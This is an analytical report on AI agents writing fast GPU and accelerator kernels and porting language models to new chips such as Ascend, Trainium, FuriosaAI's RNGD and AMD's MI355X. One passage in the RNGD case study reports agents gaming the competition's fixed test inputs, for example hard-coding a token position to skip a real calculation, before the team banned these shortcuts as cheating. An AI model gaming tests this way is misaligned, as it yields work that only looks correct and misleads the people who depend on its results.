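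Nvidia then made the best of these agent-written programs the baseline, so later entries had to beat optimized code. In April 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor ran a team of agents on all 235 problems using 27 B200s and announced a 38% speedup. In May, the announcement *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) reported an average speed of 2.24 times the baseline after one day of search.

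The strongest result so far comes from Amazon. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran more than a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 at once. The agents started from the PyTorch definition of each problem and saw neither reference kernels nor official scores. By November 11, 2026, they had a correct kernel for all 235 problems and ranked first on the three leaderboards that Amazon entered. On the 209 problems covered by those leaderboards, the kernels averaged 4.40 times the baseline's speed.

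| Problems | Speedup over baseline | Speedup at the hardware limit | Share of the limit reached | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.04× | about 10× | about 40% | 0.82 |
| Fused kernels | 3.62× | about 10× | about 36% | 0.82 |
| Low-precision kernels | 9.19× | about 38× | about 24% | 0.91 |

The share of the limit is a rough figure, calculated by dividing the first column by the second. The low-precision kernels are the furthest from the limit but have the highest score because their baseline was very slow, so a high score can be misleading. The shares probably understate the agents' work, because the limit assumes that the chip runs at peak speed throughout, which may be impossible for any real kernel.

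Amazon's results also show how much the choice of baseline matters. On Amazon's own machines, the kernels were 11.2 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's standard compiler. The same kernels, most of them timed on Nvidia's machines, were 4.47 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. Faster clocks on Amazon's GPUs explain a small part of the difference, but most of it came from the weaker compiler baseline.

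People still have to rely on tests to judge whether the kernels are correct, since the median kernel has about 7,000 lines, too many for a person to check at the rate agents write them. For one problem, the fastest early kernel passed every official test, but its rounding errors grew with input size, and it failed on sizes outside the benchmark. Fixing it cut the speedup from 5.73x to 4.17x, though the agents later built on the repaired version and reached 15.2x. Qu and colleagues say they haven't shown their kernels to be correct on all inputs.

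### Comparisons with human experts

SOL-ExecBench's baseline is agent-written, so beating it doesn't prove that a kernel is better than an expert's. A contest at the MLSys 2026 conference gives a more direct comparison. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and that no human wrote any of the kernel code. Among 245 submissions, the team took first place in a category for fully automatic entries. It also came second on the same problem in a category where agents only had to assist.

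Established libraries are a harder test, because experts have tuned some of their kernels for weeks or months. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a B200 and a prompt of a few sentences, telling it to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one without looking at that kernel's code. The agent had to build its own tests. Its kernels beat the best open-source library on eight of ten operations, running 1.14 to 2.34 times as fast, and nearly tied on a ninth.

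The agent's one clear loss was on the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, an expert-written attention kernel, where it reached 77% of the kernel's speed. AVO, a more specialized agent from Nvidia, has reached 118% on the same operation, but it could consult FlashAttention-4's source code.

In one run, the agent tried to beat an existing kernel that took 125 microseconds to compute Gated DeltaNet, a relative of attention that updates a running state. The agent's first version, in Triton, took 302 microseconds. It switched to hand-written CUDA and reached 154 microseconds after about four hours, then judged that this design was close to the limit of the chip's on-chip memory bandwidth. It started again with the B200's newest matrix instructions. The first such version took 235 microseconds, but the agent beat the existing kernel after 6.2 hours and finished at about 96 microseconds after 8.9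 hours.

This ability is recent. On twelve test cases with the same prompt, kernels written by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.51 times the speed of the reference kernels, compared with 0.67 times for Opus 5 and 1.18 times for Fable 5.1. Most of the reference kernels were strong agent-written entries from the MLSys contest.

*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from a related team, reports similar performance against a broader set of references. Fable 5.1 planned each kernel's design and Opus 5 wrote the code. On H100s and B200s, the kernels matched or beat the reference in 25 of 29 cases, with an average speedup of 1.10 times. The references included Nvidia's own cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries and some agent-written kernels. The figures are somewhat flattering because they use the best run for each case. Neither agent saw the reference's source code, but the planning agent could profile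 and disassemble the reference, so experts' work still helped.

Some of the advantage over human-written libraries comes from specialization. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin) describes Proteus, an agent system at the data company Databricks. On B200s, its kernels for the language model Qwen 3.5 122B were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM. Proteus writes each kernel for particular input sizes, while vLLM's kernels have to work for many models and sizes. In the one case the paper describes in detail, the best kernel was 1.6 times as fast, and only for batches of four.

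Agents probably do more than reproduce public code for popular AI operations. Han, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts*, using 50 operations that include sparse matrices and scientific computing. Their system wrote kernels for an Nvidia RTX 4090 using o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, both fairly weak models by current standards. It sped up most of the operations and in several cases matched or beat Nvidia's closed libraries.

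### Results on AMD's GPUs

The main comparison on AMD hardware is less current. Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues published AMD's results in *AgentKernelArena* in July 2026, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. They ran 44 of the benchmark's 214 tasks on the MI300X and gave each agent an hour and three versions per task. The table compares GEAK with Claude Code, both using Opus 4.6.

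| Tasks | GEAK, average | GEAK, median | Claude Code, average | Claude Code, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kernels in HIP | 9.04× | 3.03× | 6.08× | 3.05× |
| 20 kernels in Triton | 2.75× | 1.31× | 1.95× | 1.04× |
| 4 kernels in AMD's rocPRIM library | 1.20× | 1.17× | 1.15× | 1.11× |

Correctness was almost perfect in the published results. Only one agent failed any task, and it failed a single Triton kernel. Speed varied much more, mainly because of the starting code. The starting HIP kernels were correct but left plenty of room for improvement, while engineers had already tuned many of the Triton kernels and all of rocPRIM.

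The averages overstate how well the agents typically did. GEAK's average speedup on the HIP kernels is three times its median, so a few very large speedups account for much of the average. GEAK's median is no higher than Claude Code's. On the Triton kernels, Claude Code improved the typical kernel by only 4%.

These tasks also provide little evidence about porting, because all 44 started from a kernel that already ran on AMD's chips and the agent only had to make it faster. The benchmark has 26 other tasks that start from PyTorch code, but the published comparison doesn't include them.

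### Where performance falls

Fused kernels suit agents well, because general-purpose libraries can't provide one for every combination of operations. In *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 65% of the fused chains, 52% of the single operations and 32% of the whole networks. Fusion saves little time on a whole network when the matrix multiplications and convolutions already keep the chip busy.

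Plain matrix multiplication is difficult for the opposite reason: vendors have spent years tuning it. Amazon's kernels were furthest from the hardware limit on matrix multiplication and full model layers. Amazon's worst result, a fused kernel that ran at 0.30 times the baseline's speed, was partly self-imposed, because a code review had rejected a version that fell back on a library. Costa and colleagues' agent got its worst result on matrix multiplication.

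Performance also falls when one piece of software has to cover many input sizes. In the JustGoal experiments, Fable 5.1 averaged 1.18 times the reference speed when each run handled one size, but 0.71 times when a single run had to cover every size in the benchmark. A specialized system built around the same model lost much less, falling from 1.12 to 0.97 times. The multi-size test is closer to what an operator needs, because a serving system handles many sizes as users come and go. The operator can instead pay for a separate search for each common size, but then has more kernels to test and maintain.

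Gains shrink again inside a complete model. Brodsky and colleagues inserted generated kernels into four models on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, and kept PyTorch's version wherever it was faster. The largest gain in each model came from pooling, normalization or softmax, and none came from a matrix multiplication or convolution. Qu and colleagues plan to put their own kernels into serving software. They expect a smaller improvement than the kernel scores suggest, because that software already uses tuned libraries.

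### Has porting become cheap on these GPUs?

For a single kernel on a familiar Nvidia GPU, the first premise is close to true. An agent can do in hours what used to take experts weeks, and with good checks, most of its kernels work. Much of the remaining work is measurement. Early in Amazon's run, agents were queuing for GPUs that were only about 13% busy, because each agent reserved one while its code was still compiling. A restart that fixed this and several smaller problems raised the number of kernels tested per hour by a factor of 3.6. Databricks also found that its system's speed was limited by how fast it could check kernels. A company that wants to port quickly therefore needs both a good agent and enough of the new chips to test on.

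The premise is less secure for a move from Nvidia to AMD. PyTorch already runs on both companies' GPUs, so these benchmarks mostly measure how well agents speed up working code. The strongest results are also on Nvidia's chips, and each improvement there raises the standard that rival software has to meet. If the newest models write AMD kernels as well as Nvidia ones, the gap in software quality should narrow, since AMD's software has more room to improve. AgentKernelArena's published results are too old to show whether they do.

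## What happens on a chip the model has barely seen?

Language models write good Nvidia kernels partly because their training data contains a lot of public code for Nvidia's chips. A new accelerator has its own memory layout and often its own kernel language, and almost nobody has published code for it. Models that rely only on their training mostly fail on such a chip. With documentation, a working compiler and repeated tests on the device, agents write correct kernels much more often, but they have more trouble making those kernels fast.

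### Why an unfamiliar chip is harder

On a GPU, caches move some of the data automatically, but many AI accelerators leave that work to the program. *Autocomp* (Hong, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of matrix multiplication, which takes three nested loops on an ordinary processor. On Gemmini, an open-source accelerator design from Berkeley, the program must also clear an accumulator, copy tiles of both matrices into on-chip memory, issue the multiplications in fixed 16×16 blocks and copy the result back out.

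Small facts about the chip can make a big difference. In another of their examples, a loop sets the row spacing of each matrix just before loading it. Over 2,048 passes, this takes 4,096 setup instructions, any of which can hold up the chip. Gemmini has more than one load instruction, each with its own stored setting. A programmer who knows this can replace all 4,096 setup instructions with two, but general programming skill isn't enough to find that change.

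Kernels for Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which programmers write in a language called Pallas, follow different rules from GPU kernels. According to *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a Pallas kernel has to place its data in the right one of several memories, cut it into blocks whose sides are multiples of 8 and 128, and allow for the fixed order in which the chip works through the blocks. Pallas is also orders of magnitude rarer than CUDA in training data, so models that write GPU code fluently often call Pallas functions that don't exist.

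Hong and colleagues put software at 40–50% of the cost of developing new hardware, not counting customers' own programs. Agents that could write this software for unfamiliar chips would therefore probably help new chipmakers more than they would help Nvidia.

### From 92% to 14%

*Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the problem. It tested three language models on the same KernelBench tasks in CUDA and in Ascend C, the kernel language for Huawei's Ascend chips. These chips are neural processing units (NPUs), which are accelerators built only for neural networks. Each model got a few examples and four tries per task.

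| Model | Single operations, CUDA | Single operations, Ascend C | Fused chains, CUDA | Fused chains, Ascend C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 14% | 90% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 46% | 7% | 10% | 0% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorized patterns and haven't really learned to program new hardware. That seems too strong, because the same model, GPT-5.2, later solved most of these tasks when given better information and more attempts. Part of the drop may also come from the format, since an Ascend C answer had to be a complete operator project, and GPT-5.2 is about a year old. But the format alone is unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one from 90% to 2% on fused chains.

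### Giving the agent a manual

Tschand and colleagues tested how much documentation helps. Their benchmark, JAXBench, has 50 workloads for Google's TPU v6e, including 17 from production models and 33 fused chains adapted from KernelBench. The baseline is the output of XLA, Google's compiler. The workloads are large enough that XLA already uses the chip well on most of the matrix-heavy ones.

The main test used Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, with up to 144 attempts per workload. In the first row of the table, which shows the simplest method, the attempts were independent. In the second, the model saw compiler errors, test results and timings and could revise its code. In the third, it also had a hardware summary, a Pallas reference, annotated examples and a list of rules. The open-source agent Autocomp had distilled this material from public documents. The last row shows Autocomp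 itself, which adds a beam search.

| Method | Workloads solved, of 50 | Average speed relative to XLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 13 | 1.01× |
| Revision with feedback | 32 | 1.18× |
| Revision with feedback and documentation | 48 | 1.28× |
| Autocomp | 45 | 1.36× |

Adding documentation raised the share of correct individual attempts from 5.8% to 37.3%, with no other change to the method. Without it, about 94% of the attempts with feedback failed during compilation or when they first ran, mostly because the model misused Pallas. Compiler errors were little help because they didn't include the rules about block shapes, memory placement or order. Even with documentation, 60% of attempts failed in this way, so the agent needed many tries.

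Tschand and colleagues conclude that correctness in rare languages is limited by "information rather than reasoning", but their own test of a stronger model only partly supports this. When they repeated the experiment on five of the workloads with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Flash, the share of correct attempts without documentation rose from 1.2% to 16.9%. Pro without documentation also produced faster kernels (2.43 times XLA's speed) than Flash with it (1.59 times), and Pro with documentation reached 3.82 times. Five workloads are too few to settle whether documentation or model strength matters more, but both clearly matter, and stronger models may depend less on documentation.

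Experts still did better on the hardest kernels. Google's public library has hand-written Pallas kernels for eight workloads. These averaged 2.08 times XLA's speed, while Autocomp, using Flash, averaged 1.60 times. Autocomp beat the experts on two workloads but never produced a correct kernel for two kinds of attention that serving systems use to handle many conversations at once. For one of these, the experts' kernel was 6.9 times as fast as XLA.

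### Letting the agent collect experience

An agent can also learn from its own attempts. Zheng and colleagues built a system called EvoKernel that stores working kernels, failures and lessons in a memory shared across tasks. For each new task, it first finds stored items that look similar, then keeps the ones that have been most useful. It tracks usefulness with a number *Q* for each item, which it updates after every attempt:

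new *Q* = *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

While the agent is looking for a first working kernel, the reward *r* is +1 if the attempt works and −1 if it doesn't, and *α* sets how fast the value changes. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and an item's value starts at 0. One success raises it to 0.5, and a failure then lowers it to −0.25. Once a kernel works, a second set of values tracks which items help make it faster.

With 30 attempts per task, GPT-5.2 solved 11% of the Ascend C tasks when the attempts were independent and 22% when it could revise its code. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the same model with access to files and a command line, solved 46%. EvoKernel solved 83%. On fused chains, where GPT-5.2 had almost completely failed at first, EvoKernel reached 76% and Codex 22%.

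The memory that GPT-5.2 built also helped weaker models. Zheng and colleagues removed the solutions to 50 tasks from it, gave it to two weaker models, and tested them on those tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 6% correct to 58%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B from 4% to 32%. When these models had to build their own memory, they reached only 9.5% and 5.5% on the full benchmark. So one strong model could build the memory, and a chipmaker could share it with every customer.

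*From Experience to Expertise* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on this idea. EvoKernel gives every retrieved item the same credit for a success, including those the agent ignored. The paper's system, SAGE, makes the agent record which items it used and rewards only those. It also turns items that have helped on several operations into short rules that stay in the prompt. On 88 operations on Huawei's Ascend 910C, SAGE found working kernels for 95.5%, compared with 84.1% for the best alternative. Both figures come from open-weight models, and every system in the comparison started with some knowledge of Ascend. The benchmark differs from EvoKernel's, so the results aren't directly comparable with EvoKernel's, but they suggest that simple operations on Ascend are no longer a serious obstacle.

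An agent that learns only from experience can miss techniques it has never tried. *Beyond Experience* (Chen, Shen et al., 2026) introduces AscendEvolve, which consults Huawei's programming guides, code libraries and installed software. It checks that each source matches the installed version, because instructions for another version lead to code that looks right but doesn't compile. It also compares related code with the task before the search begins. In one case, it found that Huawei's version of an operation puts a small stabilizing constant in a different place from the reference. The agent could then reuse the tiling without copying the arithmetic.

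The gain was concentrated in the hardest of four levels, a set of eight complex fused operations. AscendEvolve passed 35% of the test cases there, compared with 4.4% for an agent that learned only from notes on its own attempts. Across all four levels, both systems had a correctness rate of 69%, and the simpler agent did better on the second level. AscendEvolve's overall score, which also counts speed, was 12% higher. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the documents nearly halved the score on the third level. Documents probably matter most where an operation needs a technique that the model wouldn't otherwise use, though almost two-thirds of the hardest cases failed even with them.

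A chipmaker could also spare the agent from writing the unfamiliar code. *Contour* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a formal description of a chip's instructions and generates a set of permitted choices, such as tile sizes and orders of work. The agent searches through these choices, and ordinary software writes the code. On Gemmini and another unfamiliar accelerator, PLENA, this approach found a correct kernel in every case. KernelCraft, an agent that writes the chip's native code directly from documentation, succeeded in 60% of the Gemmini cases and 5 of the 18 PLENA cases. Contour's agent can choose only among options the system offers, so Gao and colleagues added a second agent that can program new options when the search stalls.

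### A familiar language on an unfamiliar chip

The tests so far change both the chip and the language. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) kept the language the same and had agents write 110 common PyTorch operations in Triton for six makes of chip. These include accelerators from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two that the paper doesn't name. The table shows results for Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and for AutoKernel, a specialized kernel agent, running the open-weight model GLM-5.0. The speed column compares Claude Code's correct kernels with each platform's own versions of the same operations.

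| Platform | Claude Code, correct | Claude Code, relative speed | AutoKernel, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 92% | 0.86× | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80× | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87× | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83× | 25% |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18× | 53% |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89× | 59% |

Claude Code's correctness barely depends on the chip. This suggests that much of the collapse on Ascend C came from the programming language, and that a chipmaker can avoid it by supporting Triton well. AutoKernel did much worse away from Nvidia, but part of that comes from the language model, since Claude Code also fell to 37% on Iluvatar's chip with GLM-5.0.

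Correctness is a poor predictor of speed. On Platform A, 89% of Claude Code's kernels worked but ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the platform's own software. A buyer who relied on them would lose most of the chip's value.

Some of the failures had little to do with the language model. Zang and colleagues traced 288 recorded errors on Moore Threads to a compiler that rejects code mixing 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On Iluvatar's chip, the compiler sometimes hung or crashed, and missing features affected at least 10 of the 110 operations. Claude Code used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens on the other platforms as on Nvidia's, and took 1.7 to 2 times as long. In the worst case, all 110 operations took 18 hours instead of 9, which is a small delay if the kernels are good enough to use.

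*KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent system on two chips whose existing software differs greatly in quality. On Nvidia's B200, the system rewrote three kernels in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving software, and made a complete language model 2.1% faster. On Intel's Arc B580, its kernels for 37 fused chains of operations averaged 5.1 times the speed of PyTorch. The Intel result mostly reflects a weak baseline, and part of the gain came from doing the multiplications in a 16-bit format. But the Intel case is more relevant to porting, because a chip with poor software has the most to gain. The system can also use an existing CUDA kernel as a guide when it writes for a rarer platform such as Apple's, so Nvidia's large stock of code can help its rivals.

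### Starting from working code on Trainium

Agents do much better on an unfamiliar chip if they start from a kernel that already works. Amazon's Trainium is a good example. Its kernel language, NKI, dates only from 2024, but Amazon publishes sample kernels in it.

Hong, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp*, chose the relevant instructions for each kernel by hand and put their documentation in the prompt. Autocomp's kernels averaged 1.36 times the speed of Amazon's optimized tutorial kernels. When Autocomp started from kernels written by Amazon's specialists, it averaged 1.9 times their speed. One convolution became 17 times as fast, which reflects the slowness of the original as much as the agent's ability.

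*How we made attention 45% faster on AWS Trainium* (An and Hong, 2026) describes one of these searches step by step. The attention kernel in Amazon's tutorial took 0.558 milliseconds. It calculated exponentials, added them up and converted them to a smaller number format in three separate steps, although Trainium has one instruction that does all three. Using that instruction cut the time to 0.437 milliseconds. Storing intermediate results in a 16-bit format and swapping the two inputs of a matrix multiplication, which avoided some rearranging of data, helped bring it down to 0.385. These improvements depended on knowing the chip's instructions. The 45% speedup is less impressive than it sounds, because the tutorial was old and Amazon has since withdrawn it.

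*AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) searches for faster Trainium kernels without expert advice on how to optimize for the chip. One language model plans a change, another writes it, and a third records what made kernels faster or slower. Each round produces up to 144 new kernels and keeps the best six. On 14 kernels from real models, 16 rounds raised average attained efficiency from 49% to 61% on Trainium 1 and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2. On a kernel for the Mamba architecture, AccelOpt reached 54.6% of peak, slightly above the 52.7% reached by Amazon's best hand-written version.

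The search used open-weight models and cost $223 for all 14 kernels on Trainium 1. Sampling repeatedly from Claude Sonnet 4 gave a similar improvement for $5,807. Without the recorded lessons, the search found kernels about as good but cost more.

Feedback without documentation worked badly in JAXBench. The main reason AccelOpt did better is probably that it started with correct kernels, which showed the model what valid NKI looks like. Most of them came from Amazon's compiler. The developers' blog post, also called *AccelOpt*, says the prompt didn't need to explain NKI's full syntax because kernel languages for different chips resemble one another. AccelOpt could still get stuck. In some rounds, it produced no correct kernels for a matrix multiplication that was half as deep as the chip's hardware expects.

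Amazon has begun to supply the missing knowledge. AWS now offers agents and skills that can look up NKI documentation and error codes, write and debug kernels, and measure their performance on the chip.

### Twelve days with FuriosaAI's chip

The most informative case so far involves current models and a chip with very little public code. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes an entry in a competition held alongside MICRO 2026, a computer architecture conference. The chip was FuriosaAI's RNGD, an NPU. Programmers write for it in a recent language based on Rust and must manage memory and schedule the main arithmetic unit themselves.

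The organizers supplied three working but slow kernels from one layer of Google's language model Gemma 4 12B and asked teams to speed them up. One kernel calculates the queries, keys and values for attention, another processes attention's output, and the third computes the feed-forward block. Each handles one token at a time, so it does little arithmetic per weight and spends most of its time reading weights from memory.

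Chun's system ran for 12 days in September 2026, with up to 36 agents at once, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents wrote all the code, though a person could step in with instructions. The agents had to share scarce hardware, as each team could run only two jobs at a time on FuriosaAI's servers, for at most 70 seconds each.

To learn the chip, the agents wrote a summary of the language's manual before searching for faster kernels. They checked each of the summary's 716 citations against the manual and corrected the 33 that the manual didn't fully support.

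The agents then measured the chip's performance directly with small test programs. They found that the RNGD's two clusters of processors together load weights only 1.47 times as fast as one cluster, rather than twice as fast, because the clusters share part of the path to memory. From this they learned how fast a kernel could possibly be.

Finally, they turned compiler errors and test results into a list of rules about what the language permits. Each rule about a compiler error quoted the exact message so that an agent that later hit the error could find the explanation.

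Partway through the competition, the organizers released a new version of the programming tools and a new grader. The agents paused the search and rechecked what they knew, for example by putting forbidden code into a kernel to see whether the compiler still rejected it. Of the 141 rules they ended up with, they had confirmed 78, rewritten 16 and retired 2, and they couldn't test the other 45.

Some agents proposed completely new kernel designs, while others tried single changes to the best version so far. New designs had to compile and pass a speed estimate before they could use the device. Later in the run, a change also had to beat the current best kernel in repeated comparisons. The system averaged the gain over up to 11 pairs of runs and accepted the change if that average was at least 1.64 times its standard error.

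One change to the feed-forward block split the last multiplication so that each cluster worked on its own half of the data and the chip added the results at the end. The first attempt loaded weights more slowly than the existing kernel. An agent rebuilt it to load larger pieces at a time, and the kernel's time fell about 3%, from 241,250 clock cycles to 234,468. Much of the progress came from accumulating changes like this.

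**Results.** The last column compares each final kernel with the fewest cycles that the chip seems to need just to load the weights.

| Kernel | Cycles at the start | Final cycles | Speedup | Final time relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 250,514 | 66,817 | 3.75× | 1.22× |
| Attention output | 404,633 | 36,227 | 11.17× | 1.25× |
| Feed-forward block | 3,703,473 | 193,246 | 19.16× | 1.11× |

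The speedups differ mainly because some of the original kernels were further from the best possible speed than others. The final kernels all reach 80–90% of it. That is a much higher share than Amazon's agents reached on the B200, but the comparison is unfair to Amazon because Chun measured the limit on the real device, while SOL-ExecBench's limit is theoretical, and because kernels that mainly read weights are easier to bring close to a limit.

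With an average speedup of 9.3 times, the team ranked 7th of 79 on the public leaderboard and advanced to the next round. The result was competitive, but it doesn't show that agents beat engineers, since other teams may have used agents too.

Early on, the system relied too heavily on the compiler's estimate of how long a kernel would take. Four changes that were predicted to save 6.7–14% saved at most 2.7% on the device. The estimate was still useful for rejecting bad designs, but only measurements on the device could identify small gains.

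Measurements were also unreliable. Under the first grader, runs of the same program minutes apart typically differed by 8.5% on the attention output kernel. The new grader reduced this to less than 1%, but Chun estimates that a worthless change would still pass a single acceptance test 7–9% of the time.

The agents also proposed shortcuts that depended on the competition's fixed test inputs. For example, one kernel hard-coded the token's position as 137, which let it skip a calculation that any real use would need. Chun's team accepted such shortcuts at first to see how far they could raise the score, but later banned them as cheating, and the final kernels contain none. The new grader's varied inputs would have broken 6 of the 10 kinds of shortcut they had built.

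The study covers only three kernels on one chip, and the agents started with working versions of all three. They never had to get a first kernel running on the RNGD without an example, the step where models failed so badly in Ascend C. The team also never ran the system without the knowledge it had built up itself, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from that knowledge. The final kernels have run only on generated inputs, not with Gemma's real weights.

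### A lasting barrier or a one-time cost?

On a pessimistic reading, the drop from 92% to 14% shows that agents strengthen Nvidia's position. Nvidia's chips have the most public code, agents add to it, and later models learn from those additions too, so new chips would fall further behind. A more optimistic reading is that the missing knowledge is only a setup problem, which documents and some time on the device can fix.

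The evidence favors the optimistic reading, at least for single kernels. Chun's agents started with a manual and produced kernels that ran near the hardware limit in 12 days. That is far shorter than the two-year wait for the H100's fastest attention kernels, and less than 1% of a chip's useful life if it stays in service for four years. The chipmaker could also do most of the learning once for everybody, since EvoKernel's memory helped models that weren't used to build it.

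Some of this learning will have to be repeated, though, because the knowledge goes out of date whenever the tools change. A new generation of chips can also require relearning, as AMD's switch to a new instruction set shows. Agents can do much of the rechecking themselves, so each round probably takes days of work and device time, instead of the months of engineers' time it used to take. Chips with incomplete manuals will take longer.

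Some obstacles would remain even if a model knew everything about the chip. An agent can't easily get around a compiler that crashes, and it still needs chips to test on. Thirty-six agents sharing two 70-second jobs were enough for three kernels, but a complete model needs many more. A new chip is also usually scarcest just after launch, when its software is worst. A chipmaker that wants agents to help would do well to set aside some of its first working chips for them.

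The main reason to doubt that agents have already made porting to unfamiliar chips cheap is that the kernels they write for these chips are often no faster than existing software. When Zheng and colleagues ran EvoKernel on 70 attention operations, 97% of its kernels were correct on CUDA and 79% on Ascend. Of the correct kernels, 72% ran faster than the existing software on CUDA, but only 22% did on Ascend. The newer results from SAGE and the RNGD are much better, so this gap may be closing quickly. But neither shows agents getting a complete model running on a new chip without working kernels to start from.

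## How fast have agents moved whole models to other chips?

To serve a language model on a new chip, a company needs every kernel the model uses, software that schedules users' requests, and enough speed to justify buying the chips. Anthropic's move to AMD is the best-known case of an agent doing this work. The published time of about three days covers only part of a model.

### A weekend with one rack

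Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, told an AMD conference in San Francisco in July 2026 that one engineer had connected Claude to a rack of MI355X GPUs, told it to bring up the machine and left for the weekend (Fierce Network, *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, 2026). Brown said the team ended up with a graph of its leading model's performance "going up and up and up". Anthropic had declined AMD's offer of engineering help. *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that AMD supplied the rack and that Anthropic had expected a big project.

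Anthropic hasn't published the steps its agent took. Shan and colleagues give the closest public description of such work. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, uses Claude Code and Codex to get newly released models running on AMD and Nvidia chips. The agent fetches the published instructions for serving the model, connects them to the firm's test system and starts runs on the real hardware. If the serving software crashes, the agent looks for the cause in the source code, then either tries a fix and reruns the test or asks a person. The team does this for several chips and settings at the same time.

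Some of the resulting fixes have gone into the public software. One let the language model MiniMax M3 run on AMD's chips with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several words ahead and the large one checks them. Shan and colleagues say their team of "2.5 engineers" could not have worked this quickly three to six months earlier. They credit the agents' persistence more than their intelligence, which seems right, since much of this kind of job is finding one fault after another.

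### What took three days

The three-day figure comes from Anthropic's presentation to investors before its stock market listing. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal*, reported the start of those meetings on November 10. Two days later, 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, described the presentation, which compares 6 to 12 months by conventional methods with about three days using Claude Mythos Preview. Claude ported or wrote nearly 100% of the kernel code with little human intervention, and the result reached usable performance.

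According to a note in the presentation, the claim covers only prompt processing for one Anthropic model on the MI355X. It doesn't cover training, the full process of answering a user, or every possible optimization.

The weekend of work Brown described and the three days are probably the same project, since the chip and the length of time match. His account sounds broader, and Wallstreetcn's headline went further, describing a complete adaptation to AMD. The investor presentation is better evidence of what Claude did, because a company can face legal claims for misleading investors.

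The comparison with 6 to 12 months also seems uneven. Dozens of engineers usually need that long to adopt a new chip platform, while the three days cover one stage of one model. Dividing one by the other gives a speedup of 60 to 120 times, but the speedup for equal work is probably lower.

Prompt processing is a substantial part of serving a model, though. When a user sends a prompt, the model can process all its tokens (words or pieces of words) together. It then writes the answer one token at a time. The two stages strain a chip in different ways:

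- **Processing a prompt:** The chip reads each weight from memory once and uses it for every token in the prompt. With 16-bit weights, that is one multiplication and one addition per token for every two bytes read, or one operation per byte per token. A 4,000-token prompt therefore provides about 4,000 operations per byte.
- **Writing the answer:** Each user contributes only one token per step, so a single user provides about one operation per byte.

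The MI355X can perform about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 8 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it must perform roughly 310 operations per byte read to run at full speed. Processing a long prompt easily reaches that ratio, but writing answers reaches it only if the chip serves more than 300 users at once. This estimate leaves out the work attention adds, but it shows why the two stages need differently designed kernels. Anthropic's agent may have reused some of its prompt kernels for writing answers, but others would have needed a new design.

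Porting only prompt processing could still be useful. Many operators already process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, sending the intermediate results, called the KV cache, from the first group to the second. Shan and colleagues estimate that an 8,192-token prompt to the language model DeepSeek-R1 produces about 290 megabytes of cache. In a test between two AMD servers, data moved at 341 gigabits per second, which would transfer that cache in about 7 milliseconds. Anthropic could in principle process prompts on AMD's chips and generate answers on another company's, though there is no public evidence that it does.

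### Usable is not the same as fast

Brown's graph rose all weekend, but he didn't give its starting or ending values. Anthropic has not published what share of the MI355X's peak speed its software reaches, or how that software compares with its own software on Nvidia's chips. It has also not said how often the ported software fails under real traffic.

The missing speed could matter a great deal. In a public example on the same chip, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model on April 24, 2026, and the model was running on the MI355X a day later. Each GPU then produced about 20 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026). Developers went on to make 31 sets of performance changes, including new attention kernels and smaller number formats for the weights. Twenty-six days after the model's release, each GPU produced 2,256 tokens per second,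 more than 110 times as many.

The first version therefore worked, but at less than 1% of the speed that the same hardware reached a few weeks later. A graph of this model's performance would also have kept rising. Anthropic's software probably started above that level, and "usable" suggests that it finished well above it. But a usable speed could still leave half of the chip's potential unused.

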